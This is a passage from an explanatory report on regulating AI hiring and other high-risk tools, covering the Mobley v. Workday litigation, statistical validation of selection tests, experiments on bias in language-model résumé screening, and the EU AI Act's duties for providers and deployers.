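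California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, rely on liability rather than mandatory testing. They confirm that the state's ban on employment discrimination covers automated tools, and they make an employer's testing for bias, or lack of it, relevant to a claim. From January 2027, separate privacy regulations require the businesses they cover to tell applicants in advance if automated technology will replace or largely replace human judgement in hiring, and to assess the risks to privacy.

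*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's 2026 law also requires disclosure, but about layoffs. Since October 1, employers that must give official notice of a mass layoff have had to state whether AI contributed to it. The article cites a bill number that looks like one of Colorado's, so employers should check the statute before relying on this account.

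## The Workday lawsuit: whether a hiring score relates to the job

New York's audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. Under federal law, an employer whose test disadvantages one group may also have to show that the test relates to the job. *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco, could become the main case on how that law applies to hiring software. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and manage job applications. The plaintiffs allege that its AI features disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, which Workday denies. No court has found that the tools discriminate, and the case has not yet addressed whether their scores relate to the jobs.

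### What the plaintiffs allege

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin (2024) sets out his allegation that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and that employers had rejected him every time. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which suggests that nobody read the application. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing on contract at Hewlett Packard. His résumé listed Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and his graduation in 1995, so software could have picked up signs of his race and age without being given either.

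A long run of rejections is weaker evidence than it looks. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness's testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. Among people with a 2% chance each time, it would be about one in eight. The run also doesn't show what caused the rejections. The judge accepted it, along with the other allegations, because a plaintiff at that stage needs only a plausible claim.

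### Can a software supplier be liable?

The case relies mainly on three federal laws: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, sex and other traits, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). All three apply to employers and define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor, but Lin held in July 2024 that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

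An ordinary spreadsheet would not meet that test. If an employer uses one to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. Mobley alleges that Workday's software does take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

The judge also considered a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who used the tool without knowing this would not have discriminated intentionally, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor could be liable as an agent. She dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday discriminated intentionally and that it is an employment agency, but let the disparate-impact claims proceed.

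Her reasoning is persuasive, but it makes liability depend on how each customer uses the score. The same problem arises under New York's law, because one firm may use a score to decide who gets an interview while another never looks at it.

### The age collective and the rulings of 2026

In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). In a collective action, unlike most class actions, people take part only if they opt in. This one covers people who have applied since September 24, 2020, and whom Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" but did not recommend.

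One of the tools is Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the application and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. The judge thought a low rating could count as denying the applicant a recommendation, but left open whether anything below "strong" would.

Workday objected that employers choose whether to switch such features on, that the effects would vary between employers, and that applicants differ in their qualifications. It also said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the invitation could reach hundreds of millions of people. The judge replied that the applicants all share the question of whether the system disadvantages older applicants, and that the number of people allegedly harmed is no reason to keep them uninformed. She required only substantial allegations at this stage, and said Workday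 could ask her to break up the collective after the evidence had been gathered.

The collective grew in July 2025, when the judge refused to exclude people screened by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims*, 2025). In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). The court then refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). A higher court could therefore still end the age claim, regardless of the evidence about the software.

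The ruling of June 22, 2026 added claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that these claims can cover applicants in other states because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. The judge also let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, argue that the software treats medical leave and similar patterns as signs of poor health. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and a theory based on Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

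### Workday's defence and the missing data

Workday says that its tools make no hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. It told HR Dive that the technology "looks only at job qualifications" and that the company rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups.

On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

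- Two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and each customer configures them separately.
- For the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that the AI ever scored them.
- The plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the available data did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the outcomes.

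The hearing on both motions is set for March 9, 2027.

The second argument is strong, because software can't have harmed an applicant it never scored. The comparison of employers is less convincing. It is based on the right difference, but the people describing their outcomes joined the case because employers had turned them down. They would report mostly rejections from both sets of employers even if the features had halved older applicants' chances. A better comparison would measure the shares of older and younger applicants who advanced at one employer before and after it switched a feature on.

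The plaintiffs have struggled to get data for such a comparison. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests or its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The court also found that Workday did not control the customers' data, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it.

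Privilege makes sense here because companies might test less if every bad result could be used against them in court. But an employer deciding whether to buy the software can't rely on test results it can't see, and Workday's public assurance includes no figures.

### How an employer shows that a test relates to the job

If plaintiffs prove under Title VII that a practice causes a significant disparity, the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The plaintiffs can still win by identifying an effective and less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The ADA has a similar requirement for criteria that screen out people with disabilities. The ADEA is more lenient, requiring the employer to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. A weak validation study could therefore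 matter less to the collective's age claims than to the race and sex claims.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, describe the evidence an employer can use to show that a test relates to the job. The employer normally starts with a job analysis, a study of what workers do, which tasks matter most and what skills those tasks need. For a call centre, an analyst might listen to calls, interview staff and conclude that the most important tasks are finding the right account and calming angry customers. The employer then has three ways to connect a test to those tasks.

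| Evidence | What the employer shows | Call-centre example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Scores go with a measure of job performance | High scorers resolve more calls | Performance is known only for people hired |
| Content | The test is a fair sample of the work | Applicants handle a simulated call | Unsuitable for broad traits such as intelligence |
| Construct | The test measures a trait that the job needs | A patience test agrees with other measures of patience, and patient staff calm more callers | Needs several studies |

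A score that matches a résumé to a job posting is weak content evidence, because a posting isn't a job analysis. A manager may have copied it from an old one, or asked for a degree that nobody in the job uses. A résumé also describes skills without demonstrating them, and some applicants describe theirs better than others. An employer that relies heavily on such a score would do better to check it against later job performance.

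The measure of performance can be faulty, as the spending label was in the care management algorithm. If supervisors give older workers lower ratings for the same work, a model trained on those ratings will score older applicants lower, and its scores will agree well with the biased ratings. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a company's validation study partly because supervisors had ranked workers by a vague standard. Counting resolved calls avoids some of this bias, though staff on the worst shifts may get the hardest calls. Supervisors also shouldn't see the test scores before they rate anyone.

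### Correcting for the people who were not hired

Suppose an employer hires 200 people and finds a correlation of 0.20 between their test scores and their later performance. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) The employer hired mostly high scorers, so the scores in this group are close together, and this makes the correlation smaller than it would be among all applicants. If the standard deviation of scores is *u* times as large among applicants as among those hired, the usual correction is

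corrected *r* = *u* × *r* / √(1 + *r*² × (*u*² − 1)).

With *r* = 0.20 and *u* = 1.5, this gives 0.30 / √1.05, or about 0.29. The practical difference is modest. At a correlation of 0.20, about 56% of applicants in the top half of scores would also be in the top half of performance, compared with about 59% at 0.29 and 50% for a lottery. Even a small improvement can be useful to an employer that hires thousands of people, but it's a poor basis for judging any one applicant by the score alone.

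The formula assumes that performance rises with the score in a straight line, that it varies equally around that line at every score, and that the employer selected people on this score alone. The employer can't fully check the first two assumptions because it has no performance data for the people it rejected. Banks face the same problem, known as selective labels. The third assumption is often false because most employers also interview applicants. The result also depends on *u*, which should come from people who applied for this job. If *u* were 1.1, the corrected correlation would be only 0.22.

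Psychologists disagree about how often to make such corrections. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier research had corrected too much. Many studies test existing employees, whom the employer chose by other means, so their scores may be nearly as spread out as those of applicants. The new estimate for tests of general mental ability was 0.31, down from 0.51, and structured interviews had the highest estimate, at 0.42. Oh, Le and Roth replied in 2023 that employees' scores in such studies can still be much less spread out than applicants' scores, and that leaving out the correction then makes good tests look worse than they are.

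Both sides have a point, and the answer depends on how the employees in each study got their jobs. The Uniform Guidelines sensibly allow an employer to correct the figure if it explains how and also reports the uncorrected one. The correction does not reduce sampling error. With 200 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.20 runs from about 0.06 to 0.33, and correcting both ends gives 0.09 to 0.46.

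### Using another employer's evidence

Many employers hire too few people to run their own study. With 50 hires, a correlation has to reach 0.28 to be statistically significant, so a test with a true correlation of 0.20 would usually fall short. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer can use a study done elsewhere if the study was sound, if job analyses show that people in the two jobs do substantially the same main work, and if there is evidence on whether the test is fair to different groups. The employer cannot rely on a vendor's reputation or sales literature instead.

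Personnel psychologists have generally been more optimistic about such transfers than the medical researchers who want every hospital to run its own tests. They point out that results from small studies vary by chance alone. If 20 employers each studied 50 people in the same job, and the true correlation was 0.20 everywhere, their results could easily range from −0.08 to 0.45. An employer that trusted its own small study over a large pooled one would often be misled.

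That argument works best for a fixed test, such as the same 40 arithmetic questions everywhere. It is weaker for software that each customer configures or that a vendor keeps updating, because the borrowed study may describe a different test. Workday argues that its features vary between customers, which may help it defeat a nationwide class. But if they vary a lot, a customer would also find it harder to rely on another customer's validation evidence.

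### Federal enforcement in 2026

The federal government has largely withdrawn from this area. The EEOC supported Mobley against Workday's early motion to dismiss, citing guidance on AI in hiring that it later deleted. President Trump's April 2025 order directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate-impact theory to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC would close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month.

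The order also told agencies to identify regulations and guidance based on disparate impact for possible repeal. This makes the Uniform Guidelines vulnerable, and employers should check their current status before relying on them. Courts have often consulted the guidelines but never had to follow them. An executive order can't remove Title VII's rule on disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. Applicants can still sue, so private cases like Mobley's have become more important. AARP, which represents older Americans, has backed the disparate-impact theory in the case, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

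A second California lawsuit does not require proof of discrimination. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold AI collected information about applicants from unverified outside sources, without the applicants' knowledge or consent, and ranked them by "likelihood of success". They argue that such rankings are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which would give applicants the right to see them and dispute errors. Those rights could help applicants correct their files, but would not establish whether a ranking based on accurate information predicts good work.

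### Experiments with language models

Researchers can test general-purpose language models without any employer's data. In a paired-résumé test, they copy a résumé, change only a detail that suggests race or sex, usually the name, and compare the model's responses to the two versions. Repeating this over many résumés shows whether the detail affects the responses.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that measured bias depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. In simple prompts, an instruction to avoid bias removed it. When they added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The differences favoured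 Black over white candidates and women over men, which Title VII also forbids. The models also reacted to subtler signs of a candidate's group, such as the college they had attended, and their written reasoning gave no hint of this.

The researchers then edited the models' internal representations of race and sex, which usually reduced the gap to less than 1%. Only someone with access to a model's internals can do this, so an employer that rents a closed model would need its developer to make the edit.

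*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern when five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher and Black men lower than similar candidates, by enough to change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

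*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The models favored names common among white people in 85% of the tests and women's names in only 11%. Each test covered one model and one occupation, so these percentages measure how consistent the bias was, not how many applicants it would affect.

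The direction of bias therefore varies with the model, the prompt and the task, so an employer can't assume that a published result applies to its own system. All these models are older than those on sale in late 2026, and none of the studies tested Workday's products. An employer could run its own paired test fairly cheaply, using its real prompt, job postings and cut-off, and repeat it after each update.

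Human review may not correct a biased recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about the argument that customers keep control, though the participants were not recruiters filling real jobs.

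Models can also favour text for reasons unrelated to race or sex. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written to ones written by people, even after controlling for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés. Simple changes aimed at the models' ability to recognise their own writing cut the preference by more than half. Without such a fix, the score partly measures which chatbot an applicant used, which is irrelevant to most jobs.

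A paired test is good evidence of whether a name changes the outcome because the rest of the résumé stays the same, but it misses disparities caused by the rest of the résumé. If a model lowers the score for any employment gap, two copies of a résumé with a gap will get the same score whatever the name. The model could still reject people who took time off for cancer treatment far more often, as the plaintiff in the Workday case alleges.

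A paired test also can't show that a model picks the best candidates. A program that ranked résumés by length would pass if the names on both copies were equally long, because it would score the copies the same. An employer could find out whether a score predicts good work by using shadow deployment, hiring some people with low scores as well as high ones, and comparing their scores with their job performance a year later.

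## The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it, document the results and declare that it meets the law's requirements before selling it. Under US federal law, by contrast, an employer usually has to show that a hiring test relates to the job only after somebody has sued and proved a disparity. The Act also gives deployers separate duties once they start using a high-risk system. Its rules for these systems cover hiring, credit and most medical AI, but they do not apply yet.

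### Which systems are high-risk

A system is high-risk if its intended use appears on a list in the Act's Annex III. The list includes software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or assesses people's creditworthiness, but not software that detects financial fraud. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives CV-sorting software as an example. The provider's stated purpose largely determines whether a system is high-risk, and the weight an employer gives the system's score matters much less than it does in New York.

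Most medical AI is high-risk under a separate rule, which covers products, and safety components of products, that must undergo an outside assessment under certain EU product laws. The EU's medical device rules generally require such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a sepsis alert or a program that analyzes mammograms would normally be high-risk.

A system on the list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that copies job titles and dates from CVs into a table might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants can't, because the exemption never covers profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt, but must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted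 to drop the registration requirement, according to the law firm Cooley, but legislators kept it in a simpler form.

### New dates, and an exception for older systems

The duties for listed uses were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to August 2, 2028. The main reasons were that the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up authorities to enforce the rules.

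Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type and model, so a company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to new customers for years, and its customers are exempt too. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, despite the exemption.

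This spares companies from recertifying products that work, but it also gives them a reason not to update old models, because thorough retraining may make the whole law apply. A model that nobody updates can drift, as EuroSCORE did. Buyers in 2028 should ask when the provider first sold the version on offer.

### What the provider must show

Six of the provider's duties together amount to a test of fitness. The Omnibus changed these duties little. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in a copy of the Act.

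Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable harms, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider chooses the thresholds, but it can't wait for the test results and then pick the measure on which the system did best.

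Article 10 comes closest to requiring external validity. The data used for training and testing must suit the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. The provider must also record what it assumes the data measure, which is a question of construct validity. Under this rule, the developer of the care management algorithm would have had to record that it used spending as a measure of need, which might have led someone to question that choice.

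The provider must also examine the data for bias, which is difficult without knowing people's ethnicity or health. The Omnibus lets providers process such sensitive data if no other data, including synthetic data, would be enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Deployers now have a similar permission but are not required to use it.

Accuracy and robustness must be "appropriate" and consistent over the system's life (Article 15). In the instructions for use, the provider must state the accuracy it measured, the intended use, the circumstances in which the system may fail and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups (Article 13).

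Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, and the provider must help them stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much. The article does not clearly require anyone to measure whether overseers catch mistakes. The hiring experiment in the previous section suggests that being free to overrule the AI may not be enough.

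Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after the sale, for as long as the system is in use. No general US rule requires this of medical AI makers. The Commission was going to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. Under the Omnibus, it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, three months before the first duties begin.

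### What the deployer must do

Deployers have lighter duties, mostly in Article 26. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor its operation. If they see a serious risk, they must stop using the system and tell the provider. They must also make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative.

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use (Article 27). They describe how and how often they will use the system, who will be affected, what harm those people might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then send the results to the national authority. The Omnibus lets them reuse parts of the impact assessment that data protection law often requires.

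| Deployer and use | Must assess the impact on rights? |
|---|---|
| Private shop ranking job applicants | No |
| City council ranking job applicants | Yes |
| Bank scoring individual borrowers | Yes |
| Public hospital using a sepsis alert | No, unless the use is also on the list |

The first row is the hardest to justify, because a large private employer can reject far more people than a small council, and the rejections matter as much to the applicants.

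### A CV-ranking tool crosses a border

Suppose a German company trains a CV-ranking tool on 300,000 applications to German employers and, in 2028, sells it to a private supermarket chain in Portugal. German schools grade from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), so the tool has learned to favour low grades. Portuguese schools grade from 0 (worst) to 20 (best), so the tool moves good students down the ranking.

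In the provider's German test, 70% of the applicants whom recruiters considered suitable ranked in the tool's top fifth. The provider now tests the tool on 500 past applications from Portugal. Local recruiters consider 100 of them suitable, but the tool places only 41 of those in the top fifth. After the provider converts the grades, the tool places 62 there. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 52% to 71%, so the tool may still work less well in Portugal than in Germany, and the provider would need a larger sample to find out.

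| | Provider in Germany | Employer in Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Sets thresholds, tests on Portuguese applications, looks for bias | Checks that the instructions cover Portugal and these jobs, chooses and prepares overseers, informs its workers |
| Records | Technical file, sources and gaps in the data, instructions that give the 62% figure | Automatic logs, for at least six months |
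| During use | Analyses performance, corrects faults, reports serious incidents | Monitors results, reports problems, tells applicants about the tool |
| Outside check before use | None | None |
| Outside check later | National authority | National authority |

The provider could avoid the Portuguese test by limiting the intended use to Germany. If the supermarket then used the tool in Portugal anyway, it would breach its own duty to follow the instructions. Either the provider or the supermarket therefore has to address the difference between the countries, which is an advantage over a law based only on selection rates.

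The Act does not clearly require the employer to test the tool on its own applicants. The employer's duty concerns the input data, and the tool could misread CVs that are accurate and typical of Portuguese shop workers. Monitoring may also miss this because of selective labels, meaning that the employer sees job performance only for the applicants it hires. The employer would be wise to run the tool for a few weeks first without using its rankings, and then to have recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked CVs.

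The other gap is that the Act does not explicitly require evidence that the applicants recruiters prefer do the job better. The tool predicts what recruiters think of an applicant, and the provider must record the assumption that this opinion reflects how well the applicant would do the job. The US Uniform Guidelines call for evidence of that link when a test puts one group at a disadvantage.

An employer can also become a provider without intending to. If the supermarket set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs instead of using the German product, it would turn the chatbot into a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties itself. Under the Omnibus, the chatbot's developer must then share known limitations and give access for testing, unless the developer has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Many developers will presumably rule them out.

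### Self-assessment and outside review

For hiring and credit systems, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. Among the high-risk uses the Act lists, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can currently require a check by an outside body. National authorities can later demand the documents and data. Fines for breaking these duties can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

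A medical device maker normally has to satisfy a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products. The notified body will check whether the device meets the AI Act's requirements as part of its usual assessment. It can get access to the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if it finds the manufacturer's inadequate. Bodies already designated for medical devices can do this work under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028. The Commission must specify by August 2, 2027 where existing product law protects people equally well, so that some AI Act duties can be limited.

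Outside review is therefore available for software that reads mammograms but not for hiring software, which can turn down thousands of applicants. The usual justification, which is reasonable, is that faulty medical devices can kill and that there are too few qualified reviewers to examine every hiring tool. Without outside review, self-assessment depends heavily on inspections, and New York's experience with complaint-driven enforcement is discouraging. European applicants should at least find it easier to complain, because deployers must tell them that a high-risk system is involved.

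Independence alone does not guarantee a useful audit. New York requires independent auditors, and some of them still tested tools on random numbers. A notified body can do better because the law specifies what it must check and gives it access to the data. But its approval does not show that patients benefit, as a trial could.

### Standards and guidelines in late 2026

Companies can't test against terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" without more detail. The EU leaves much of that detail to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Companies don't have to follow their standards. But once the Commission has reviewed a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

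The standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a note last updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, the two organisations decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation went well, and to leave any comments for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They called this exceptional and temporary.

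By October 2026, one harmonised standard was in place. EN 18286 took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It describes a quality management system, which sets out how a provider should organise its procedures and responsibilities. The standards most relevant to fitness for use were still drafts. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May, and a Luxembourg government sheet on Portail Qualité also lists the standards on transparency, human oversight and bias as unfinished. A provider therefore has no finished official standard yet for deciding whether its Portuguese test was good enough.

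Outsiders also have trouble following how these standards are developed. On November 27, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The European Commission's guidance on which systems are high-risk is also late. The Act required it by February 2, 2026, but the Commission did not publish its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) until May 19. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that consultation ran until July 23 and that the final version was due by the end of the year. It does not seem to have appeared by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that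 national authorities are expected to follow them.

### Should the law set numbers?

The Act sets no minimum accuracy for any of these uses. This arguably lets a provider choose an easy threshold, pass its own test, and declare the system compliant. In the Portuguese example, the provider could set the threshold at 40% and sell the tool without converting the grades.

The defence is that no single number would work. Mukundan and colleagues write that "no universal accuracy threshold establishes validity", and the earlier cases support them. In the MASAI trial, two radiologists working without AI found 73.8% of cancers, so normal practice would have failed a requirement of 80% sensitivity. Yet 80% would be alarmingly low for a chatbot that tells people whether their chest pain can wait. A minimum PPV would not work either, because the same model can meet it at a specialist hospital and miss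 it at a general one.

The case against a single threshold for all high-risk systems is convincing, but it doesn't justify letting providers withhold their own thresholds from buyers. Article 9 already requires providers to set these thresholds before testing. If the instructions for use also had to state each threshold and the reason for it, a buyer could see that a threshold of 40% was low. Standards could go further and set minimums for narrow tasks, such as detecting one disease in one type of image.

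### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose a different remedy, called a Validity Case. The institution that relies on an AI system would state the exact claim behind its decision, give the evidence for that claim, and accept limits where evidence is lacking.

The Validity Case builds partly on NIST's voluntary guidance. MEASURE 2.5 of NIST's 2023 risk framework says organisations should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before deploying it. The accompanying playbook distinguishes construct, internal and external validity, and warns about proxies for qualities such as honesty or "hireability". It advises organisations to document their assumptions, consult domain experts, and respond when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was tested. The Validity Case would turn this advice into seven questions that an institution must answer.

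| Question | For the CV-ranking tool | Does the AI Act ask this? |
|---|---|---|
| What claim supports the decision? | Low-ranked applicants would be worse shop workers | Partly; the employer need not say what it takes a low rank to mean |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | They show only what recruiters thought | Partly; the provider records its assumptions |
| What could undermine the inference? | Grades may reflect the quality of a school | Mostly, through the duties on risk and bias |
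| Why does the evidence apply here? | The provider tested 500 Portuguese applications | Yes for the provider, barely for the employer |
| What reliance is justified? | Deciding which CVs to read first, perhaps | Partly, through the intended use |
| Who must answer a challenge? | A named person who can reverse a rejection | Partly; applicants can ask for an explanation |
| When must reliance change? | After a new version or a new type of job | Mostly for the provider |

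An assessor would then reach one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must withdraw or rewrite it. If there is too little evidence, the institution must find more, narrow the use or wait. If the evidence supports a limited use, only that use may go ahead. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions.

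Mukundan and colleagues apply this to the employer from the first section, which treats a forecast that somebody will leave within a year as a sign of poor diligence. The employer would have to remove the word "diligence" from its guidance to managers and from the reasons it gives applicants. It also couldn't reject people automatically until it had evidence about the full range of applicants, because the model had been checked only on people the firm had hired. The AI Act would probably not require either change.

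The proposal would therefore add most to the deployer's duties, and it would also add a remedy. Under the Act, a provider that discovers the mistake with Portuguese grades must correct the tool, but the Act does not clearly require anyone to reconsider the applicants the tool ranked too low.

It could also reach uses that the Act's list may miss. For example, software that summarises medical notes for doctors may not count as a medical device. Yet in a study of 100 emergency visits that Mukundan and colleagues cite, 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential for harm was low. Anyone who had to defend the claim that a summary is faithful to the record would need to count such errors.

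The Validity Case has mixed results when applied to the earlier cases. The second question would probably have exposed the faulty labels behind the care management algorithm and the first version of Epic's sepsis model. The fourth would have ruled out New York audits based on random scores. But better questions don't give a small hospital more sepsis cases or solve an employer's problem with selective labels. In such cases an honest assessment would find the evidence too weak, and the institution may have no affordable way to improve it.

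Cost is another difficulty. A shop that hires 50 people a year can't pay an independent assessor to review each tool, and Mukundan and colleagues accept that a provider's evidence can be shared but can't replace a local justification. They acknowledge that a completed template proves nothing by itself, and that nobody has tested whether assessors would agree with one another or whether decisions would improve. A regulator could start with tools that reject applicants before anyone reads their applications. Several assessors could review the same tools independently, which would soon show how far they agree.
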